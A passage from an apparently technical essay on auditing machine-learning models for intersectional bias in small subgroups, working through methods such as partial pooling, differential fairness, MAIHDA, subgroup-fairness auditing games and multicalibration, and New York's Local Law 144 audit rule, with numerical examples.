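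Bootstrapping needs a second correction because redrawing the sample adds another round of noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated groups with identical true rates, the 95% ranges from an ordinary bootstrap never included the true variance of zero. Ranges with both corrections included it more than 99% of the time. They then tested whether a model trained on Adult identified high earners at different rates by race and by age. The uncorrected method indicated a definite disparity in both cases, but the corrected ranges included zero. The corrected results don't show that the model was fair, because some of the groups were tiny.

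Subtracting the noise also partly gets around the three premises, which concern whether an auditor can identify the groups that a model disadvantages. Showing that some groups are disadvantaged, without identifying them, takes much less data. Suppose a model selects 45% of the people in half of the 2,592 subgroups and 55% in the other half, and the auditor has 20 people from each subgroup. That is too few to detect a five-point difference in any single subgroup. But the variance of the observed rates across subgroups would be about 0.0149, compared with about 0.0125 if the model treated everyone alike. The excess is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This test would use about 52,000 records, compared with 6.8 million to test each subgroup separately.

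An auditor with this result would know that selection rates vary between small groups, as they would under diffuse bias, but not which groups do badly or whether the differences are justified.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When a group is too small for a clear answer, the test's result depends on what the auditor assumes at the start. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two tests with opposite assumptions. Both check whether a model performs well enough for every group, for example with at least 70% accuracy, rather than equally well for all of them.

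The "optimist's" test presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise. If *m* is the model's accuracy in a group of *n* people and *c* is the required accuracy, the model fails only if, for some group,

$$m + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} < c$$

The "pessimist's" test presumes that the model is unfair. The model passes only if, for every group,

$$m - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}} > c$$

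The figure of 1.64 replaces 1.96 because each test looks for a difference in only one direction. Here are the results for one group and a required accuracy of 70%:

| People in group | Observed accuracy | Range | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 42–78% | fair | unfair |
| 20 | 80% | 65–95% | fair | unfair |
| 1,000 | 60% | 57–63% | unfair | unfair |
| 1,000 | 80% | 78–82% | fair | fair |

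Both tests' results depend on the data when a group has 1,000 people, but with 20 people each test returns its starting assumption, whether the model was right about 12 of them or 16.

The optimist's and pessimist's tests can give very different results. Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and calculated the highest accuracy standard at which the models counted as fair under each test. It was 94% under the optimist's test, set by a group of 492 single men over 25, but only 12% under the pessimist's. The lower figure came from a group of two divorced or separated men aged 25 or under, for whom the models' average accuracy was 67%.

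A presumption of fairness rewards companies for collecting little data on a minority, because they will then rarely fail the test. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found little sign of it in 18 datasets, where scores on both tests tended to rise as they trained models on larger shares of the data. This is weak evidence, because they measured accuracy partly on people whose records the models had been trained on, which tends to raise accuracy as the training data grow. A company could also leave its model unchanged and decline to collect more data for the audit.

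Presuming unfairness gives developers a reason to collect data, but with 2,592 subgroups almost no model could pass. A developer's easiest response would be to define fewer groups. The pessimist's formula can also be too lenient. If a group has only one member and the model is right about that member, the standard error is zero and the group passes with a lower limit of 100%. A Bayesian range like the one Ferrara and colleagues use would fix this.

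Himmelreich and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on the risks of the application. That seems right, since wrongly approving a model that recommends films does much less harm than wrongly approving one that detects cancer. US disparate-impact law requires the worker to show a disparity first, which can be impossible for a worker in a group of ten, no matter how severe the disparity is.

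### Gaps that the data can't confirm

An auditor can also decline to give a verdict. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on the test by Ferrara and colleagues. The paper proposes a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the 95% range for a group's gap runs from a lower limit *ℓ* to an upper limit *u*, the significant excess is

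$$\mathcal{E} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\ \ell) & \text{if the observed gap is zero or positive}\\ \max(0,\ -u) & \text{if it is negative}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model selects each of two groups 15 points less often than everyone else. The larger group's range is −25 to −5, so its significant excess is 5 points. The smaller group's range is −40 to +10, which includes zero, so its significant excess is zero. Averaging the significant excess over all groups gives a score for the whole model. Unlike a count of failed tests, this score depends on how large the confirmed gaps are.

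When a test finds no gap, the gap may be small, or the group may be too small for the test to detect it. In the paper's artificial data, the model correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a large group but only 70% in several small ones. The test confirmed this 15-point gap in 9% of groups with about five positive cases, 52% of those with about 30 and 95% of those with about 120. Real datasets show a similar contrast. A model trained on Adult had confirmed gaps in about 61 of 221 subgroups. For German Credit, with only 500 people in the test data, an average of 0.3 of 31 subgroups had confirmed gaps. The German Credit model may have been fairer, but these figures can't establish that.

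The paper therefore recommends treating an unconfirmed group as unresolved. Auditors should publish the raw gap, its range, the number of people and the smallest gap they could have detected. They can then collect more data or combine the group with related ones, as partial pooling does. If they still suspect harm, they should examine how the model works, its inputs and its owner's documented practices. The Rotterdam journalists did this when they changed people's recorded traits and ran the model again. The number of migrant mothers in the city doesn't limit this kind of experiment, but the experiment can't show how accurate the model is about them.

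The paper also uses the idea in training. Its method, SAFER, heavily penalises gaps that the training data support and barely penalises the rest, because a model can close a chance gap in its training data without treating new people any better. In one experiment, a method that penalised every gap reduced the average gap in very small groups by 9 points in the training data but by less than 4 points in new data. With a similar loss of accuracy, SAFER reduced it by about 10 points in the training data and 7 points in new data.

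SAFER in effect adopts the optimist's presumption, and the paper acknowledges that this can leave a real disadvantage in a small group uncorrected. As with the optimist's approach, companies have an incentive to test fewer people, because doing so can lower their score. The paper recommends publishing the smallest detectable gap, which would reveal this tactic.

### New York's 2% rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Unlike the federal Uniform Guidelines, its rules require auditors to calculate impact ratios for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity, such as Hispanic men and Black women. But an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, according to the rules as published by American Legal Publishing. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this exception after employers, law firms, software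 developers and advocacy groups commented on an earlier draft, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

A company that uses the exception must still justify the exclusion in its published summary and give the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate, according to the National Law Review. A reader can divide that rate by the highest group's rate to get the missing impact ratio.

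The 2% threshold is flawed because it is a share of the people audited, while the reliability of a rate depends on how many people are in the group. In an audit of 500 applicants, a category of ten people meets the threshold, so the auditor has to calculate a ratio that a single decision could change substantially. In an audit of a million, the auditor may leave out a category of 19,000, which is large enough to reveal a gap of less than two percentage points. Once an audit covers more than about 9,700 people, the rule lets auditors exclude groups of 194, the number needed to detect a fall from 50% to 40%.

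The threshold also excludes nearly every group that a diffuse bias would affect. At most 50 separate groups can each make up 2% of a dataset, and if the 2,592 European subgroups were equally large, each would make up 0.04%. New York's categories don't include parenthood or recent moves, so the ten older single mothers would appear in the audit only as part of much larger groups. For the categories the rules cover, a minimum number of people would be a better threshold than a percentage, especially if auditors also had to publish the smallest gap they could have detected.

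## Estimating disparities in small groups with help from larger ones

When a group is too small to give a reliable rate, an auditor can combine its results with a prediction based on related groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose a model approves 3 of the 12 applicants in a subgroup, or 25%, while the results for related groups predict 50%. If the auditor gives the prediction as much weight as 20 people, the estimate is

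$$\frac{3 + 20 \times 0.5}{12 + 20} = \frac{13}{32} \approx 41\%$$

The gap between the group's rate and the prediction shrinks from 25 points to 9. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.50 to 0.81, so the group now passes the four-fifths rule.

In general, the group's own data get a weight of *n*/(*n* + λ), where *n* is the number of people in the group and λ is the weight of the prediction. The prediction therefore matters less as the group grows. If the model approved 30 of 120 people, the estimate would be 29%. *MESD* (2026), which compares how stable the explanations of a model's decisions are across subgroups, uses the same formula.

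The right value of λ depends on how far the true rates of small groups tend to be from their predictions. If that typical distance is τ and the predicted rate is *p*, then λ = *p*(1 − *p*)/τ². A weight of 20 therefore corresponds to a typical distance of about 11 percentage points. Auditors can estimate τ from the variance of the observed rates, after subtracting the noise as Lum and colleagues did, an approach called empirical Bayes.

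The benefit of pooling depends on how good the prediction is. The next table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for a group of 12 with a predicted rate of 50% and a λ of 20:

| Group's true approval rate | Error using only the 12 people | Error with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 | 5 |
| 40% | 14 | 8 |
| 30% | 13 | 13 |
| 20% | 12 | 19 |
| 10% | 9 | 25 |

Pooling reduces the error if the true rate is within about 20 points of the prediction and increases it otherwise. If τ really is 11 points, few groups are more than 20 points from the prediction, so pooling improves the average estimate. But pooling is least accurate for the groups farthest from the prediction, which include those the model treats most harshly.

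### Differential fairness and its prior

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, extend the four-fifths rule to every combination of protected attributes. A model is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome *y* and every pair of subgroups *i* and *j*,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(y \mid i)}{P(y \mid j)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

If all subgroups have the same rates, ε is zero. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.223. Unlike the four-fifths rule, the definition also covers ratios of rejection rates, which can be much more unequal than approval rates.

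Their example is an invented university that admits these applicants:

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |

The university rejects 31% of the applicants in the bottom right cell and 7% of those in the top left. The first rate is 4.5 times the second, and ε is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.51. For gender alone, ε is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87. Foulds and colleagues prove that ε for a single attribute cannot exceed ε for the combinations, so a model that is fair to every combination by this measure is also fair to women and men overall. The reverse does not hold, since the model that approves only Black men and white women has an ε of zero for each attribute and an infinite ε for the combinations.

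The measure also becomes infinite if a fair model happens to reject everyone in one tiny group. To prevent this, Foulds and colleagues use a prior that in effect adds α imaginary approvals and α imaginary rejections to every group. If the model approved *k* of *n* people, the estimated rate is (*k* + α)/(*n* + 2α). This is partial pooling with a λ of 2α, except that the prediction is always 50%, regardless of the approval rates in related groups. With an α of 10, 3 out of 12 again becomes 41%.

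With many attributes, the result depends mostly on α. In the extreme case, where no group has more than one member, the estimated approval rate is α/(1 + 2α) for a group whose member the model rejected and (1 + α)/(1 + 2α) for a group whose member it approved.

| α | Lowest estimated rate | Highest estimated rate | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 92% | 2.40 |
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 48% | 52% | 0.10 |

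Every model that approves at least one person and rejects at least one gets the same ε, regardless of whom it approves. With an α of 10, all these models meet the four-fifths standard. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) concludes that the estimate can't be trusted when there are many groups and little data. It adds that a group with no members in the data gets a rate of exactly 50%, so it never sets the highest or lowest rate, even if the model would treat its members worst. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) also calls the measure uninformative when there are many protected attributes.

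A better prediction makes the estimates more accurate. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed 50% with a logistic regression that adds up separate effects for each attribute. A group's estimated rate could then differ from this prediction if the group had enough data to justify the difference. The researchers estimated ε from 1% of the Adult census data and compared the result with estimates from all of it. The average error was 2.11 with raw counts, 0.74 with the simple prior and 0.34 with the new model. An error of 2.11 means the ratio between the best- and worst-treated groups is wrong by a factor of eight, while 0.34 means a factor of 1.4.

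On the COMPAS data, though, a Bayesian logistic regression with no allowance for departures did better still, with an error of 0.21 compared with 0.39. These comparisons covered at most 16 groups, after the researchers had merged the rarest racial categories. The researchers also measured error against the median estimate from all their models on the full data, so the errors indicate how quickly the models converge, not whether they are right.

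### A regression that can add a term for each combination

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a related method that can include or leave out each interaction effect separately. Their main test used hospital records of people with diabetes. They trained a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days and assumed that the hospital would offer extra care to the 20% with the highest scores. They drew samples of 5,000 admissions and divided each into 32 groups by race, age and sex. One sample contained 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 people.

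The regression predicts each group's rate by adding up terms. There is a term for each race, age band and sex, a term for each of the 32 full combinations, and terms for clinical facts such as the number of earlier hospital stays. With 32 separate terms for 32 groups, an ordinary regression would simply reproduce the raw rates. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso, which penalises large terms. It chooses the terms θ that minimise

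$$\sum_{a} \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\left(\text{predicted}_a - \text{observed}_a\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

Here $n_a$ is the size of group *a*, σ² is the variance of a single person's result, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. The estimates equal the raw rates when there is no penalty and approach a single shared rate as the penalty grows. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression to part of the data and checks its predictions on the rest.

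The lasso sets many terms to exactly zero. If the other terms stay fixed, the term for a combination is zero unless the gap between the group's observed and predicted rates exceeds $\lambda\sigma^2/(2n_a)$. If this threshold is 20 points for a group of 12, a 25-point gap produces a term of 5 points. In a group of 120, the threshold is 2 points and the same gap produces a term of 23 points. In a group of six, the threshold is 40 points, so the term is zero.

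The researchers treated the full set of 73,988 admissions as the truth and measured six quantities, including selection rates and false positive rates. Averaged over 20 samples, the regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. But two simpler methods that shrink every group's estimate towards one overall average did about as well, so the extra accuracy doesn't show that the regression found real interaction effects.

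Its main advantage is that it also provides confidence intervals. Lasso estimates are deliberately biased, so the usual intervals would be too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues use the lasso to select terms, then fit a second regression that penalises only the terms the lasso left out. They repeat both steps on many artificial datasets, created by adding randomly chosen prediction errors to the fitted rates. The resulting intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than intervals based on each group alone.

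To find out whether separate effects are enough, the researchers fit one regression without interaction terms and another with them, then use an F-test to check whether the added terms improve the fit by more than chance would. They tried this on a study of speech recognition software from Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, which used 4,282 recordings of 105 people and found the highest error rates for Black men. The researchers found a significant interaction between race and sex when they treated every recording as independent, but after averaging each speaker's recordings they found separate effects of race and sex and no significant interaction. The second analysis is more reliable because recordings of the same person are not independent. With so few speakers, though, it could easily miss an interaction.

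The test also had mixed results on artificial data. It detected a penalty that applied only to middle-aged white patients, and found no significant interaction when the effects of age and race added up. But it also found an interaction in data where only the number of diagnoses mattered. These tests also leave out the terms for full combinations, because a regression that reproduces every group's rate has no remaining error to test. With three attributes, an auditor can test for interactions between pairs this way, but not for a pattern that appears only when all three are combined.

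### MAIHDA and the split between additive and interaction effects

Public health researchers use a similar method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). They mostly use it to study illness, but an auditor could use a model's decision or mistake as the outcome instead.

The method fits two regressions. The first gives each combination of attributes its own departure from the overall average, and assumes that these departures follow a bell curve. For yes/no outcomes, it measures them in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If *V*₁ is the variance of the departures, the share of all variation that lies between combinations is

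$$\frac{V_1}{V_1 + 3.29}$$

where 3.29 is the standard figure for the variation between people within a combination. The second regression adds a separate effect for each attribute. The variance that remains between combinations, *V*₂, is the part that those separate effects can't explain, so (*V*₁ − *V*₂)/*V*₁ is the additive share and the rest is interaction. As with the interaction formula for selection rates, the answer depends on the scale, which here is log-odds.

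In *Intersectional inequalities in COVID-19 hospitalisation and mortality*, Löve, Priebe and colleagues (2026) applied the method to all Swedish adults from March 2020 to March 2022, a period with 15,895 COVID-19 deaths. They divided each of two age groups into 40 combinations of sex, income, education and type of birth country. Among people under 70, differences between combinations accounted for up to 25% of the variation in mortality. Among men aged 70 or over who were born in low-income countries, those with low incomes and little education were nearly four times as likely to die in the first wave as those with more of both.

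Even when much of the variation lies between combinations, however, interaction effects may be small. *Social inequalities and the risk of multimorbidity in Mexican adults* examined who had several illnesses at once, using 48 combinations of sex, age, schooling, work and social security. The combinations accounted for 24.6% of the variation. That share fell to 0.0% once the researchers added separate effects for the five attributes, so those effects explained all the variation between combinations that the method could detect.

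Because the method assumes that departures follow a bell curve, it also pulls small groups towards their predictions. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated blood-sugar measure for 33,000 people in 384 groups. The observed group averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, but the estimates only from 34.2 to 48.1. The method still can't produce reliable estimates for the smallest groups, and *Health inequities in functional limitation among Mexican older adults* cites a recommendation to exclude groups of five or fewer.

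### How shrinkage can hide diffuse bias

Diffuse bias consists of interaction effects, and a method that pulls groups towards an additive prediction shrinks those effects. *Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a MAIHDA study of who claims benefits, presents this shrinkage as a strength because it prevents false positives, especially in small groups. It does prevent them, but it also shrinks real penalties, because the calculation can't distinguish a real penalty from chance in a small group.

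Suppose a model treats 47 of 48 groups exactly as their separate attributes predict. In the last group, those attributes predict a 50% approval rate, but the model approves only 27%. This severe penalty adds just 0.02 to the variance between groups. If the groups otherwise differed as much as they did in the Mexican study, separate effects would still explain 98% of that variance, and an auditor might conclude that interactions hardly matter. Using the correct variance of 0.02, MAIHDA would estimate the last group's approval rate at about 49% if it had 12 members, and at 42% if it had 100.

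The usual response is to let the data determine the amount of shrinkage, which works better when the bias is widespread. If half of the small groups had true rates of 25%, the other half had true rates of 75%, and the predicted rate for all of them was 50%, the typical distance τ between true and predicted rates would be 25 points. The estimate for the group with 3 approvals out of 12 would then be 31% instead of 41%. The estimates therefore show more of each interaction effect when a model has many of them, but a severe penalty on a single small group remains hidden.

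Choosing interactions for their predictive accuracy doesn't solve this problem. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) is a successor to Herlihy and colleagues' regression that estimates separately how much to shrink the effects of single attributes, pairs and full combinations. In one test with race, sex and age, most of the improvement came from the overall average and the single attributes, and allowing for pairs made the estimates slightly worse. Detecting a penalty that affects only one group does little to improve accuracy averaged over all groups. The researchers warn that their method biases estimates towards "less disparity" and could make a model look fairer than it is.

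Testing the fit helps when groups are above the resolution limit, but a non-significant interaction doesn't justify dropping it from the model. Herlihy and colleagues were similarly cautious when they found no detectable differences in false negative rates in their diabetes data. They attributed this to small samples and didn't conclude that the rates were equal.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw and pooled estimates together. For the group of 12, they would look like this:

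| Estimate | Approval rate | 95% range | Ratio to the predicted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 25% | 9–54% | 0.50 |
| Pooled, with a λ of 20 | 41% | 25–58% | 0.81 |

The raw range assumes all rates are equally plausible beforehand. Both ranges include 50%, so neither establishes a disparity, but a reader can see that the group passes the four-fifths rule only because of the prediction. Himmelreich and colleagues object that Bayesian estimates of fairness don't support the same statistical and ethical analysis as confidence intervals. The pooled range depends on an assumption about how similar the groups are, which is a good reason to state λ and show how the result changes with other values.

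### Borrowing from the same group elsewhere

Partial pooling is most useful when an auditor wants reasonable estimates for many groups and has reason to think the variables' separate effects explain most of the differences. It can also keep an auditor from pursuing dozens of gaps produced by chance. It is a poor way to rule out a suspected penalty on one combination of variables, because the prediction assumes that the penalty doesn't exist.

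An auditor can avoid that assumption by using data about the same group from other places. Khodak and colleagues adapted their method for several clients that use the same model but hold separate data. The clients share only each group's average and size, not individual records. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. When samples were small, using results from the other places roughly halved the typical error of the estimates compared with raw rates, and improved the estimates in all but two places.

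This kind of pooling can preserve an interaction effect. If one employer has ten applicants who are older single mothers and recently moved, data on other women and other recent movers can't show how a model treats the combination. But if 100 employers use the same model and each has ten such applicants, the combined 1,000 are enough to measure the group's selection rate to within about three percentage points. The employers would have to record all four characteristics the same way, and someone would have to suspect this combination or search for it.

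## Requiring fairness for every subgroup that a rule can describe

An auditor who can't guess which combination of attributes a model penalises can try to check every combination. The audit can't require fairness for every possible set of people, though, because any imperfect model would fail on the group of people it got wrong.

Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to groups that a simple rule can pick out using only people's protected attributes. One kind of rule, a conjunction, lists the values that members must share, such as Black, female and over 50. Another, a linear rule, gives points for each attribute and includes everyone whose total reaches a cut-off. With one point for each of these three traits, a cut-off of three picks out the same group, and a cut-off of two picks out everyone with at least two of the traits.

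These rules can pick out only some of the possible groups of people. Twenty applicants can form just over a million different groups, but if the auditor knows only two numbers about each applicant, such as age and income, linear rules can pick out at most 382 of them. Statisticians measure the flexibility of a family of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of people the rules can divide in every possible way. For linear rules with two attributes, that number is three. If the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data, a group that does badly in one sample will probably do badly in the next.

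### Weighting each gap by the size of the group

Subgroup fairness requires that, for every group *g* in the chosen family,

$$P(g) \times \left|P(\text{selected}) - P(\text{selected} \mid g)\right| \le \gamma$$

The first factor is the group's share of the population, the second is the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. A second version compares false positive rates, and its first factor is the share of the population who belong to the group and lack the predicted property.

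The product is the number of approvals a group is missing, or has in excess, as a fraction of all decisions. In the earlier example, Black women made up 10% of the 1,000 applicants and had an approval rate of 10%, compared with 50% overall. The product is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 40 missing approvals out of 1,000 decisions.

Measuring missing approvals takes much less data than measuring each group's rate, because a small group can't be missing many approvals. With ten yes/no attributes, about 15,000 records are enough to be 95% confident that the estimates of the product for all 59,048 groups are within 0.01 of the true values. Twenty attributes define about 3.5 billion groups, but 28,500 records would be enough. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially.

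Small groups are still as hard to measure as before. The ten older single mothers who had recently moved lost five approvals out of 10,000 decisions, a product of 0.0005. In a sample of 15,000, an error of 0.01 equals 150 decisions, but the sample would include only about 15 of these women.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

An auditor still needs a way to find the worst group without checking billions of them. Kearns and colleagues showed that this is the same problem as learning to predict the model's decisions:

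1. List each person's protected attributes and the model's decision about them. The auditor doesn't need the model's other inputs.
2. Train a second program to predict the decision from those attributes alone, using only rules from the chosen family.
3. If a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, the group it describes has an unusually high or low selection rate.

Suppose the model selects half of all applicants. A rule that predicts one decision for a group's members and the other for everyone else is then correct in a proportion of cases equal to

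$$\frac{1}{2} + 2 \times P(g) \times \text{gap}$$

if it makes the right guess about which side does better. The most accurate rule therefore describes the group with the largest weighted gap. In the example of a model that approves only Black men and white women, a rule based on race or sex alone is right half the time. Predicting rejection for Black women and approval for everyone else is right 75% of the time, which matches the formula, because Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average.

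Because the equivalence also works in the other direction, a fast method that always found the worst group would solve a learning problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution, even for conjunctions. But worst-case datasets may be rare, and ordinary methods such as logistic regression and boosting often learn useful rules in practice, so an auditor can use them to search for badly treated groups. Anyone can verify the gap for a group they find by counting, but these methods may miss a group, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

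The method that Kearns and colleagues used in their experiments can miss the problem that motivated it. It finds linear rules by linear regression, which weights each attribute by how much it helps predict the decisions. In a perfectly balanced dataset where the model approves only Black men and white women, race and sex both get a weight of zero, so the regression identifies no disadvantaged group, even though a linear rule can describe Black women. The auditor could solve this by adding an input for being both Black and female, but would have to do the same for every other combination that might matter.

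### A game between a learner and an auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use the auditor to train fairer models. They treat training as a game between two programs, a learner and the auditor. The learner first trains the most accurate model it can, and the auditor finds the group with the largest weighted gap. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the learner trains another model with a penalty for unequal treatment of that group. The auditor then finds the worst remaining group based on the average behaviour of all the models so far, and the process repeats.

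The result is a collection of models, and the system picks one at random to decide about each applicant. The group rates are therefore averages over the random choice of model, and two applicants with identical records can get different decisions.

Kearns and colleagues proved, for two versions of the game, that the collection would approach the most accurate mixture that satisfies the fairness requirement if both programs could always find the best response. One version is certain to finish in a reasonable number of rounds but needs a great deal of computation in each. The other, which they used in their experiments, is simpler, but the proof guarantees success only as the number of rounds grows without limit. The guarantee also depends on the cap on penalties. With the cap they chose, even a finished game could exceed the tolerance by 0.1, almost four times the unfairness of the unconstrained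 model on their main dataset, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

### The 2018 experiments

The first experiment used records of 1,994 US communities. The models predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime, and the auditor could define groups with 18 attributes, mostly about race. The most accurate model misclassified about 12% of communities and had a weighted gap in false positive rates of about 0.025. Eliminating the gap raised the error rate to about 21%. A model that always predicted low crime would have been wrong 30% of the time.

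In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) then tested whether such a demanding requirement was necessary, since a model that is fair by race and by sex might usually be fair to their combinations too. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates for one attribute at a time, and others to equalise them for all groups that a linear rule could describe, and audited both.

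| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did fairness on single attributes carry over to subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | only partly |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | almost completely |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | only partly |
| Student | 396 | 5 | no consistent relationship |

On three of the four datasets, models that were fair on single attributes did much worse in the subgroup audit than models trained to pass it. The exception was Law School. Its small number of attributes doesn't explain the difference, since Adult had even fewer and still showed the gap.

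Some of these differences are very small. On the Student data, the best single-attribute model still had a weighted gap of 0.002, while the subgroup method reached zero. With 396 students, a gap of 0.002 is less than one extra false positive. The communities data give stronger evidence. The subgroup method cut the weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005, so the worst group's excess or shortage of false positives fell from about 52 communities to fewer than ten, but the model misclassified about 80 more communities overall.

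The researchers also checked their auditor against an exhaustive search of the groups defined by 400 linear rules, which used only the percentages of white and Black residents. At first, 61% of these groups had a weighted gap above 0.02, and the model wrongly predicted high crime more often for largely white communities. By the seventh round the bias had reversed, and by the thirteenth it had reversed again. The swings then became smaller, and after about 1,300 rounds no group had a gap above 0.0028. On the Adult data, however, the game was still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds.

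All these results are in-sample, meaning the researchers measured fairness on the training records, so part of the improvement may have come from closing gaps that arose by chance. Kearns and colleagues said they were testing the algorithm, not how well its results would carry over to new records.

### Exact searches and tests on new data

Later researchers replaced the regression with a search that can guarantee its answer. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the make-up of two populations, such as the people a model selects and the people it rejects. Maximum subgroup discrepancy is the largest difference in any group's share of the two:

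$$\mathrm{MSD} = \max_{g}\left|P(g \mid \text{selected}) - P(g \mid \text{rejected})\right|$$

When a model approves only Black men and white women, Black women make up none of the approved people and half of the rejected ones, so the discrepancy is 0.5.

The search uses mixed-integer optimization, a general method for problems in which some of the choices are yes or no, such as whether to include an attribute value in a conjunction. For each family of rules, the solver calculates an upper limit on the inequality that any rule in it could reveal, and discards the family if that limit is below the largest inequality found so far. In the worst case, it still has to examine an enormous number of rules. To avoid relying on tiny samples, the researchers considered only groups with at least ten people in the data.

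They tested it on ten comparisons from the 2018 US census survey, with up to 14 protected attributes and more than five billion possible groups. The search nearly always found the best answer within ten minutes, and samples much smaller than the full datasets gave similar values. The mathematical guarantee requires more data. With 14 yes/no attributes, an auditor would need about 104,000 people from each population to be 95% sure that the true discrepancy was no more than 0.05 above the measured one.

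Němeček and colleagues (2026) proved that the same group is worst under both this measure and subgroup fairness. For any group, the discrepancy equals the weighted gap divided by *P*(selected) × *P*(rejected). In the example, the discrepancy is 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The division matters when an employer is selective. Suppose 10,000 people apply, half of them women, and an employer hires 200 men and no women. At equal hiring rates, 100 women would have been hired. Those 100 hires are 0.01 of all decisions, so a model that excludes every woman satisfies subgroup fairness with a tolerance of 0.01. The maximum subgroup discrepancy is at least 0.51, because women make up none of the people hired and 51% of those rejected. An auditor who uses subgroup fairness therefore has to set a much lower tolerance when few people are selected.

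The 2026 experiments also exposed weaknesses in the older auditor. The researchers first searched the census data itself for unequal outcomes. Among groups that a linear rule could describe, their search consistently found larger weighted gaps than the 2018 program did, even when limited to five minutes. The comparison favoured the newer method because it sometimes started from the older program's answer and tried to improve on it. Still, the results showed that the older program could classify a model as fair while missing a group with a larger gap.

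They then trained models on 10,000 people from each of five datasets and tested them on another 10,000, usually with a tolerance of 0.01 for false positives. On the training data, the new models met the requirement almost exactly. On new people, the largest gap was slightly above the tolerance, but mostly less than 1.5 times the tolerance. It was clearly smaller than for models trained without a fairness requirement. The loss of accuracy was modest. On one dataset, about public health coverage, the 2018 method exceeded the tolerance even on its training data and was also less accurate.

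This is better evidence than the 2018 results, but the new people came from the same state and year as the training data, so it doesn't show what happens when applicants change.

Although one dataset had 56 million possible conjunctions, the researchers never had to impose the requirement explicitly on more than 47 groups in any test. Correcting a few large gaps brought every other group the search could find within the tolerance on the training data. Needing so few corrections makes training practical, but it is partly a result of the definition, since a tolerance of 0.01 allows almost any treatment of a sufficiently small group.

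### Calibration within every subgroup

Subgroup fairness applies to decisions. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies to predicted probabilities. It requires that, for every group *g* in a chosen family and every predicted value *v*,

$$P(\text{outcome occurs} \mid \text{prediction} = v,\; g) = v$$

In practice, researchers allow a small error. If a model gives some applicants a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% of the women among them should repay, and so should about 70% of those over 50.

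The original method repeatedly searches for a group whose predictions are wrong on average and corrects those predictions. Suppose a bank's model gives 400 applicants the same 50% chance of repaying. The applicants are 100 women over 50, 100 younger women, 100 men over 50 and 100 younger men. Of the women over 50, 80% repay, compared with 40% of each of the other three groups. That makes 200 repayments from 400 applicants, so the model is calibrated for applicants as a whole. The next table shows the corrections when the family of groups contains only women, men, people over 50 and younger people.

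| Group that the method checks | Share who repay | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting predictions | | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Women predicted at 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Over-50s predicted at 60% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Over-50s predicted at 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Women predicted at 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
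| Men predicted at 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The first correction makes the predictions for younger women worse, and a later one repairs them. The method also finds the error specific to older women, although the family didn't include them as a group. After the first step, women, and only women, have a prediction of 60%, so checking people over 50 at that level means checking older women.

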